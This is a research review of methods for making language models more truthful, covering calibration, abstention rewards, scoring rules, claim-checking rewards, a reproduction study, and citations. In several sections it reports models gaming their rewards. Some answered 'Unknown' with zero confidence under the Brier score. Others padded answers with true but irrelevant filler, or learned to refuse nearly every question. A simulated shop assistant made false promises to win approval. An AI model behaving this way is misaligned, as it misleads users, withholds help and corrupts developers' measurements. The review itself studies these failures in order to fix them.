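Xie and colleagues propose a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning as a repair. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the average ECE on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included judgements of whether answers were correct, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

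They also report that further GRPO or DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but their figures only partly support this. ECE improved, falling to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it is a poor test of what such training does to a well-calibrated model.

The repair did have a practical benefit. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, and the system could get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up documents for 58% of questions.

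### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why models state made-up facts and why later training doesn't stop them. They first show that pretraining a model to predict the next word leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns, for example, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday.

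The proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements the classifier accepts. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and next-word training tends to keep it small. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the classifier gets 10% of birthday statements wrong, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model generates will be false.

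A related result links errors to rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen.

These results apply to pretrained models. A chat assistant could still avoid the errors by abstaining, and OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable.

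The second argument explains why assistants abstain too little. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L).

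| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score if 30% sure | Average score if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since getting an elevator's capacity wrong is worse than getting an acronym wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

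They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy as the headline score would have rejected it. When the penalty was stated in the question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining had no benefit, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

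The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to establish that benchmarks are the reason models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that most popular benchmarks reward guessing, and they argue that developers choose models and methods by these scores. They did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results. Raters' dislike of refusals and the lower scores that reward models give hedged answers also encourage guessing, and changing the benchmarks would remove neither.

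### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did vary the reward in training, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If one attempt abstains and another is wrong, the model learns nothing from a reward that scores both at −1, whereas TruthRL's reward favours the abstention.

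The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They also tried other rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
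| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The trained model behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. TruthRL produced half as many wrong answers as the reward that treated abstentions as errors, and its accuracy was less than four points lower. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

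Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model in the last row would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which varies by use.

The results above are also among the method's best. Wei and colleagues tested two models, each with and without retrieved documents, on four benchmarks. Wrong answers became much less common in all four settings, but average accuracy fell slightly or moderately in three of them.

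The method also depends on a reliable checker. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model judge whether answers were correct. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model refused nearly every question. It answered only 3.6% wrongly, but it answered almost none correctly, probably because such rules reject correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts half of its right answers, only 40% of its attempts earn a point and the other 60% lose one. Its average reward for answering is then −0.2, so it does better by abstaining.

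Supervised training can also make a model abstain too often. An older method, R-Tuning, teaches a model to write "I don't know" for questions it repeatedly failed. A model that had solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems abstained on 91.3% of them after R-Tuning on CRAG. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A model can answer and state how sure it is, rather than only choosing whether to answer. Training can reward accurate confidence with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating the true probability of being right. One such rule is the Brier score, a loss equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

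Take a model that is right 60% of the time. If it says 60%, its average loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it says 100%, it loses nothing when right and 1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. In general, the average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so for any given answer the model scores best by reporting that chance honestly. The second term is also zero when p is zero, so a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

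Tan and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit this loophole. When they trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. The same happened with log loss, another proper scoring rule. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Adding one point for a right answer closes the loophole. The average reward for an honest model is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right. But if the Brier loss counts double, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At p = 30%, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average and giving up scores 0. With log loss in place of the Brier score, giving up scores higher whenever p is below about 65%.

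The table shows the trained models' accuracy on the hardest questions in two mathematics datasets and in a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, from which the researchers had removed some of the sources.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
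| Correctness and double Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The theory correctly identifies which rewards are safe, but it doesn't predict when a model will exploit an unsafe one. The double Brier score did no harm on BigMath but destroyed performance on DeepMath, a difference Tan and colleagues don't explain. They found the most overconfidence with the correctness-only reward, and good calibration on BigMath with the single Brier score.

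Ma and colleagues are less satisfied with RLCR, a method introduced by Damani and colleagues in 2025 that combines correctness with a single Brier score. On the AIME24 competition problems, it reduced overconfidence by more than half, but accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% under ordinary GRPO. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This doesn't contradict the theory, which describes the best possible policy rather than the course of training. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, and across all five mathematics benchmarks RLCR was less than one point behind GRPO when models trained with either method had to state their confidence.

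Ma and colleagues' method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated percentage. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Tan and colleagues object that a confidence reward based on the plain difference between confidence and outcome isn't a proper scoring rule. Under such a reward, a model that is right 60% of the time would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the stated percentage partly with the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same question.

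All of these experiments used small models and questions with answer keys. The resulting percentages may still not help users, who may ignore or misread them.

### How often recent models err and abstain

Large commercial models still answer many questions when they should abstain. Wei and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on their four benchmarks. On average, o3 answered 66.7% of questions correctly and 32.7% incorrectly, and abstained on less than 1%. GPT-5 answered 65.1% correctly, so it would rank below o3 on a leaderboard that counted only right answers, but it answered 28.3% incorrectly and abstained on 6.6%.

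Telling a model the penalty for errors helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when a wrong answer lost three points, each model still scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at that penalty means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty.

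The website Live in the Future lists results for models from the first half of 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. Since these add up to more than 100%, the hallucination rate is presumably the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The figures are secondhand and newer models have since replaced all three, but the differences are large enough to suggest that developers have considerable control over how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

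Newer models don't always make up fewer facts, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 showed.

There is less evidence on the stated confidence of mid-2026 models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their writers and to state their confidence. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as guessing, or worse, with average confidences of 73% and 88%.

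For five of the six models, confidence was no higher when the match was right than when it was wrong. Lee chose the three texts because they defy stereotypes; for example, a 17-year-old wrote the most formal one. Results from three such texts can't show how the models behave on ordinary factual questions.

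## Putting fact-checking into the training signal

The experiments on abstaining and stated confidence relied on answer keys, which don't exist for a biography or an explanation of a disease. To reward accuracy in long answers, developers can have software check each claim and use the results alongside raters' choices or instead of them. They can also show raters more evidence before they choose.

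### Checking an answer claim by claim

In a typical checker, a language model first splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "He died in Princeton" becomes "Albert Einstein died in Princeton". The checker then searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim. Finally, a language model reads the passages and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.

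An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because a true claim gets the same mark when the search finds no evidence for it.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main checkers differ. FActScore splits text in a way that suits only biographies. SAFE covers other subjects and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers objected that this relevance check also removes many claims worth verifying. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, but it credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the question.

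A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, so researchers often combine precision with a measure of how much the answer tells. With S supported claims out of T, precision is P = S/T, and

R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want. With K = 10, the earlier answer about Einstein, which had four supported claims out of five, has a recall R of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53. Cutting it down to the Nobel Prize gives perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.18.

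Developers can train on these scores by pairing a model's most accurate draft with its least accurate one for DPO, or by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The second method needs a fast checker, because training has to score every new answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. The checking alone used 32 high-end processors.

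### Methods that score long answers

Training a model on more accurate text can make it less accurate. In a pilot study reported in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model write biographies with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written without them, its precision without documents fell to 23.5%. They think the model learned to state things it didn't know.

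FLAME trains a model on its own drafts. For each question that calls for facts, the model writes four answers, and a checker computes the share of correct claims in each. The answers with the highest and lowest shares become the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Other pairs reward following instructions, as judged by the model itself. During supervised fine-tuning, FLAME also replaces human-written answers to factual questions with the model's own.

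In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, ordinary DPO on the instruction-following pairs lowered biography precision from 44.7% to 42.3%, while FLAME reached 47.9%. Compared with ordinary training, FLAME reduced errors per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and slightly increased the number of correct facts. The model also followed instructions about as well, winning 51.2% of comparisons.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single sentences as well as whole answers. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the checker supports every claim in it. Training raises the probability of good text and lowers that of bad text, so it doesn't need pairs. The F1@100 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 0.62 to 0.87.

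Most of that gain came from longer answers. The average number of claims per answer rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. If precision had stayed at 77.4% while the number of claims doubled, F1@100 would still have reached about 0.87. Unsupported claims also rose, from roughly 15 to 28 per answer. Someone who wants thorough coverage may prefer the trained model, but copying its facts into a report would also mean copying more errors.

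Chen and colleagues use the checker's results directly as a reward, in a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO:

r = S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μw

The main term is close to factual precision. The λ term rewards detail, and w is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1 in their main version. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. They did not check these results with human raters, because of the cost.

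### Methods that score short answers

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the facts in a model's written reasoning, since a model can reach a right answer through invented steps. The reward is the sum of the share of supported facts in the reasoning, a score for the final answer (+2 if it is right, +1 if the model declines to answer, −1 if it is wrong), and a small bonus or penalty for format.

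Leaving aside the reasoning, a model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 3p − 1 for answering and 1 for declining. Answering has the higher average reward only when p is above two-thirds, a higher threshold than TruthRL's 50%. One of their models got under 2% of a sample of SimpleQA questions right, so it should decline nearly all of them. With training, its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the share of right answers stayed at 1.7%, or 5 of the 300 questions. Fewer wrong answers are a benefit, but the model hadn't become better at recalling facts.

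*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's knowledge before training it. The model answers each question six times. If at least one answer is right, *FAITH* counts the model as having the knowledge. If all six answers mean the same thing, it counts the model as honest, although this is closer to consistency than to honesty as defined earlier. The resulting "knowledge state" is described in words in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus or penalty of up to 2 points that depends on the state. Another model can then revise the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

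In Dong and colleagues' formula, the state depends only on the question, so every answer to a question gets the same bonus. The bonus therefore can't make declining to answer worth more than guessing.

### Correcting the raters' choices

A developer who already has preference data can fact-check the answers in it and reverse the misleading pairs. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, call their version F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in a public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated, then swapped the two answers wherever the chosen one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. In the Einstein case, this would reverse every pair in which a rater chose the myth over the truth.

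F-DPO also puts more weight on pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. The loss for those pairs is

−ln σ(β(m − λ))

where m is the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss before multiplication by β. In ordinary DPO, updates get weaker as the model learns to rank a pair correctly. Subtracting λ keeps them strong until m approaches λ, which Chaduvula and colleagues usually set to 100. When both answers have the same label, the loss is that of ordinary DPO.

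The F-DPO experiments used seven small and medium-sized models, trained on 45,000 preference pairs, some of which contained false answers that were generated for the purpose. GPT-4o-mini then scored new answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, and lower than the original model in six. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%.

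The improvement was much smaller on other questions. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions, no model's hallucination rate changed by more than two percentage points, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The rates were already low, so there was less room for improvement. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide better evidence because they have an answer key. On those, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

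GPT-4o-mini's scores are weaker evidence because the same model labelled the training data. They also partly measure things other than truth. In one example, the judge gave an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it went along with a request to break into encrypted communications, and gave a refusal 9. Under the labelling instructions, the judge had to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so a cautious correct answer could lose to a blunt one, a bias many reward models already have.

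### How true filler raises the reward

A bad answer can get a high reward even when the fact-checker is perfect. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, nine of them supported. FactGRPO's main reward term gives it 9/11, or 0.82. Deleting the false claim raises this to 9/10, or 0.90. Adding twenty true but irrelevant claims raises it to 29/31, or 0.94, even though the false claim remains. If a model can add at least ten such claims, it can raise its score more by adding them than by deleting the false one.

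The relevance term is too small to stop padding from raising the reward. Even if the judge approves of the original answer and rejects the padded one, the padded answer scores higher, 0.94 to 0.92. Deleting the false claim while keeping the judge's approval scores highest, at 1.00, but the model has to identify that claim first, whereas it can add safe facts without doing so.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about him, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They added the relevance term to address this, and tested different combinations of terms.

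| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

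The reward that led to the highest factual precision also produced the answers that the judge, GPT-4o, rated lowest. Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated both precision and detail in those answers. Adding the relevance term lowered precision somewhat but produced answers the judge preferred to the original model's. Raters' preferences, or a judge that imitates them, are therefore still useful in training for truthfulness, because a fact-checker doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question.

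A stricter reward removes the advantage of filler. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer with an unsupported claim scores 0 with or without padding. But this reward also encourages short answers, because each extra claim adds a chance of error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with thirty claims 21% of the time. The method relies on the drift penalty to keep the model from changing too much.

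*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) combines scores for the answer's relevance, the share of its claims that someone could verify, and the share that match the model's own reasoning. This reduces the reward for filler, but a claim that matches the reasoning can still be false if the reasoning is wrong.

### What an independent test found

Each of these methods improved results in its creators' experiments, which used different models, data, checkers and scores. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first followed each paper's setup as closely as they could, and did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five.

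Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's gain in accuracy, but it was smaller. FLAME beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons on following instructions, so the replication did not support the original claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference.

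FactAlign's published model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points of F1@100, while a separately retrained model lost 2.6 points. The retraining left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed into FactAlign's training. They had also found no gain without that data.

On 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals by KnowRL's published model rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score excludes refusals, which made the reproduction look successful. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model with the full recipe, it hardly ever refused. With the learning rate in the released code, or without the preliminary fine-tuning, it refused at least 97% of the time by the end of training. The reward favors refusing when the model is less than two-thirds certain of its answer, and the training settings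 apparently determine whether the model learns to refuse.

Amatya and colleagues found that FactGRPO raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other factual prompts. The original gain was about 20 points, but Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the training. FAITH improved results on two of four datasets. Its average gain was 0.3 points, compared with a published gain of 1.2 points for the version without Wikipedia revision, and the model almost never declined to answer.

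They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the resulting models with the original. The short questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. For long answers, the models wrote biographies and responded to Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied factual requests. VeriScore checked the claims, and a language model marked any that didn't address the request. The table shows some of the results.

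| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
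| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FactGRPO and FAITH were much worse on TruthfulQA, where their training had changed the form of their answers.

Two gains were significant, both on biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH had higher precision, but it had learned in training to reply in a word or so, and its average biography contained 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, a small gain that was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of facts a reader is assumed to want from 20 to 23.

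Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In one, about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not know him and then explained what garden designers do. The main term of the reward gave this answer 0.93. The example comes from a first run without the relevance term, but adding the term in a second run made no measurable difference.

Among the methods that wrote long answers, FactGRPO still had the lowest share of biographies with irrelevant claims, and the highest share was 46%. The reward formula clearly rewards filler, but this experiment doesn't show that the formula caused the filler. A tenth of the usual training may have been too little for the model to learn to add filler to raise its reward.

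Counting only relevant claims as correct lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the models that gave long answers. That is probably an overestimate, because the automatic filter often removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

### How much the failed reproductions prove

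These results are a good reason to distrust the published gains, but they don't prove that claim-checking rewards fail. The common test used one small model and trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, so the original claim about full training remains untested.

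The comparison was also unfair to FLAME in one respect. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but Amatya and colleagues reused answers from an older and larger Llama model for supervised fine-tuning in the common test. By the reasoning behind FLAME, this could train the smaller model to state things it hasn't learned.

The checker adds further uncertainty. When the researchers replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, biography precision fell by about 20 points for every model that answered at length. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO becoming significantly better than the untrained model. In two runs on the same answers, the software extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. The choice of evidence affects the scores more than the choice of training method, so a gain of a few points with one checker isn't strong evidence that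 a model has become more truthful.

### Showing raters what they missed

Developers can also improve the evidence that raters see. In the simulated shop, the customer approved of false promises because it judged the conversation before learning what it had bought. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method from Liang and colleagues, simulates what happens next before asking for the judgement. A customer who was promised an 8K screen learns that the television lacks one and can penalise the assistant.

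Real people tried two shop assistants, and the one trained on these later judgements was less misleading. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes for users across three kinds of simulated advice, and some carry-over to other tasks. They acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many steps.

Hindsight helps most when a false statement has consequences that the person will notice. Someone who believes that Einstein failed mathematics may never find out otherwise, so simulating the next week of their life wouldn't change their vote. The simulation also needs accurate facts. In the shop, these came from a table of product features, but simulating the results of medical advice would require information about what the treatment does.

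For ordinary factual questions, raters need evidence about the claims themselves. Letting them search is not enough. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Google or Wikipedia, and the workers still missed most errors. Giving the judge the relevant text can help more, as Chandna and colleagues found when they repeated the passage experiment with the full text. But their judge was a model, and people under time pressure may read a long passage less carefully.

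People can disagree about whether even a short passage supports a claim. In the hand-labelling by Amatya and colleagues, the two researchers saw each claim with up to ten search results and agreed only 78% of the time on whether the results supported it. They had picked an even mix of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, so agreement on a typical set could be higher. Where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A developer with little money for human checking could therefore have people review mainly the rejected claims.

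Developers could also have a second model write a critique that lists possible errors for the rater. This might make raters give more weight to errors, as the list of error types did for the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. But a critique can be wrong and still persuade people, as the false arguments did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If developers trained the critic on raters' approval, it could learn to persuade raters even when it is wrong. A critique that quotes a source for each objection would at least give the rater something to check. To measure the effect of critiques, developers could have raters judge the same pairs of answers with and without them, on questions where the right answer is known, and count how often raters choose it.

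## How models cite sources and how often the sources support the text

A quotation helps a rater only if it supports the claim it accompanies, and the same is true of the links that chat products now show users. Researchers who check these links often find that the page supports only part of the sentence, or none of it.

### Where the links come from

Products that cite web pages in their answers generally follow the same steps. The system turns the question into search queries, retrieves candidate pages, and ranks and filters them. It then adds text from the selected pages to the model's input, and the model writes its answer. To cite a page, the model writes a short code after a sentence, and the software turns the code into a link.

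In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched for and cited sources when answering 129 everyday questions. The agent could run up to 15 searches per question, and each search returned up to 10,000 characters from each of five pages. It retrieved a median of 12 different pages per question, and its answers had a median of 29 citation markers pointing to a median of six pages.

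A model can also write a reference from memory, generating the author, title or web address as it would any other text. These details follow few patterns, so they are as easy to get wrong as the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues. The cited page may not exist, and even if it does, the model did not check it while writing the sentence that cites it.

A model can also write the answer first and then search for pages that support it. The search may find a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of this by taking correct answers to short factual questions and attaching the most similar sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Raters judged 51% of the results reasonable and supported, compared with 84% when people had chosen the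 passage.

Links don't show which pages shaped an answer, however the system attaches them. A page can influence the answer without being linked. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a review of research on how AI search picks sources, warns against treating displayed links as a complete record of what a system retrieved. A linked page also may not be the source of the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss traced the workings of a model that writes from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model could therefore recall from pretraining that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize, then link to a retrieved page that it hadn't used for the claim.

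Citations also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model answer again from the same material, whether it cited a particular page changed 15% of the time.

This matters mainly to users who want to know whether the model read a page that contradicts its answer. Users who only want to confirm a claim just need the linked page to support it.

### Training models to quote evidence

When developers first trained models to cite sources, one aim was to help raters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. It then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

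OpenAI's contractors compared pairs of these answers. In the full procedure, they were asked to rate how trustworthy the references were and mark how well each claim was supported, though most of the detailed ratings were optional. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors didn't have to do their own research. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison, far longer than the crowdworkers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. Only the final choice between the two answers was used in training, but the instructions put unsupported information first among the things to consider in that choice.

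The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. When the references were removed, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, and both figures were higher than GPT-3's.

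GopherCite, a system that Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind, attached to each answer a single quotation from a page found through Google. While the model was quoting, the software allowed only words that matched the page exactly, so the model couldn't invent a quotation. Raters judged whether each response was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better of two responses.

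After supervised training alone, 50% of GopherCite's first answers to short factual questions passed both tests. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised this to 80%. On questions that called for an explanation, reinforcement learning and choosing among 16 answers raised the share from 36% to 67%. Also declining the 30% of questions on which the system's answers had the lowest rewards raised the shares to about 90% for short factual questions and 80% for explanations.

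*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system. Raters saw an extract of up to 500 characters next to any answer based on a search. They judged whether the question called for a search, whether each answer was plausible and whether the extract supported it. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a model given only a prompt to search.

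Glaese and colleagues also fact-checked Sparrow's claims in 100 conversations themselves and judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They add that anyone who looks for mistakes will find them easily.

### Supported but false

These projects made it easier for raters to judge whether evidence supported an answer, but a supported answer can still be false. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that firemen burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

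The model GopherCite started from scored higher for truthfulness, at 31%, but partly because more of its answers contained no information. The share of answers that were both true and informative was almost the same, at 21% for the original model and 22% for GopherCite.

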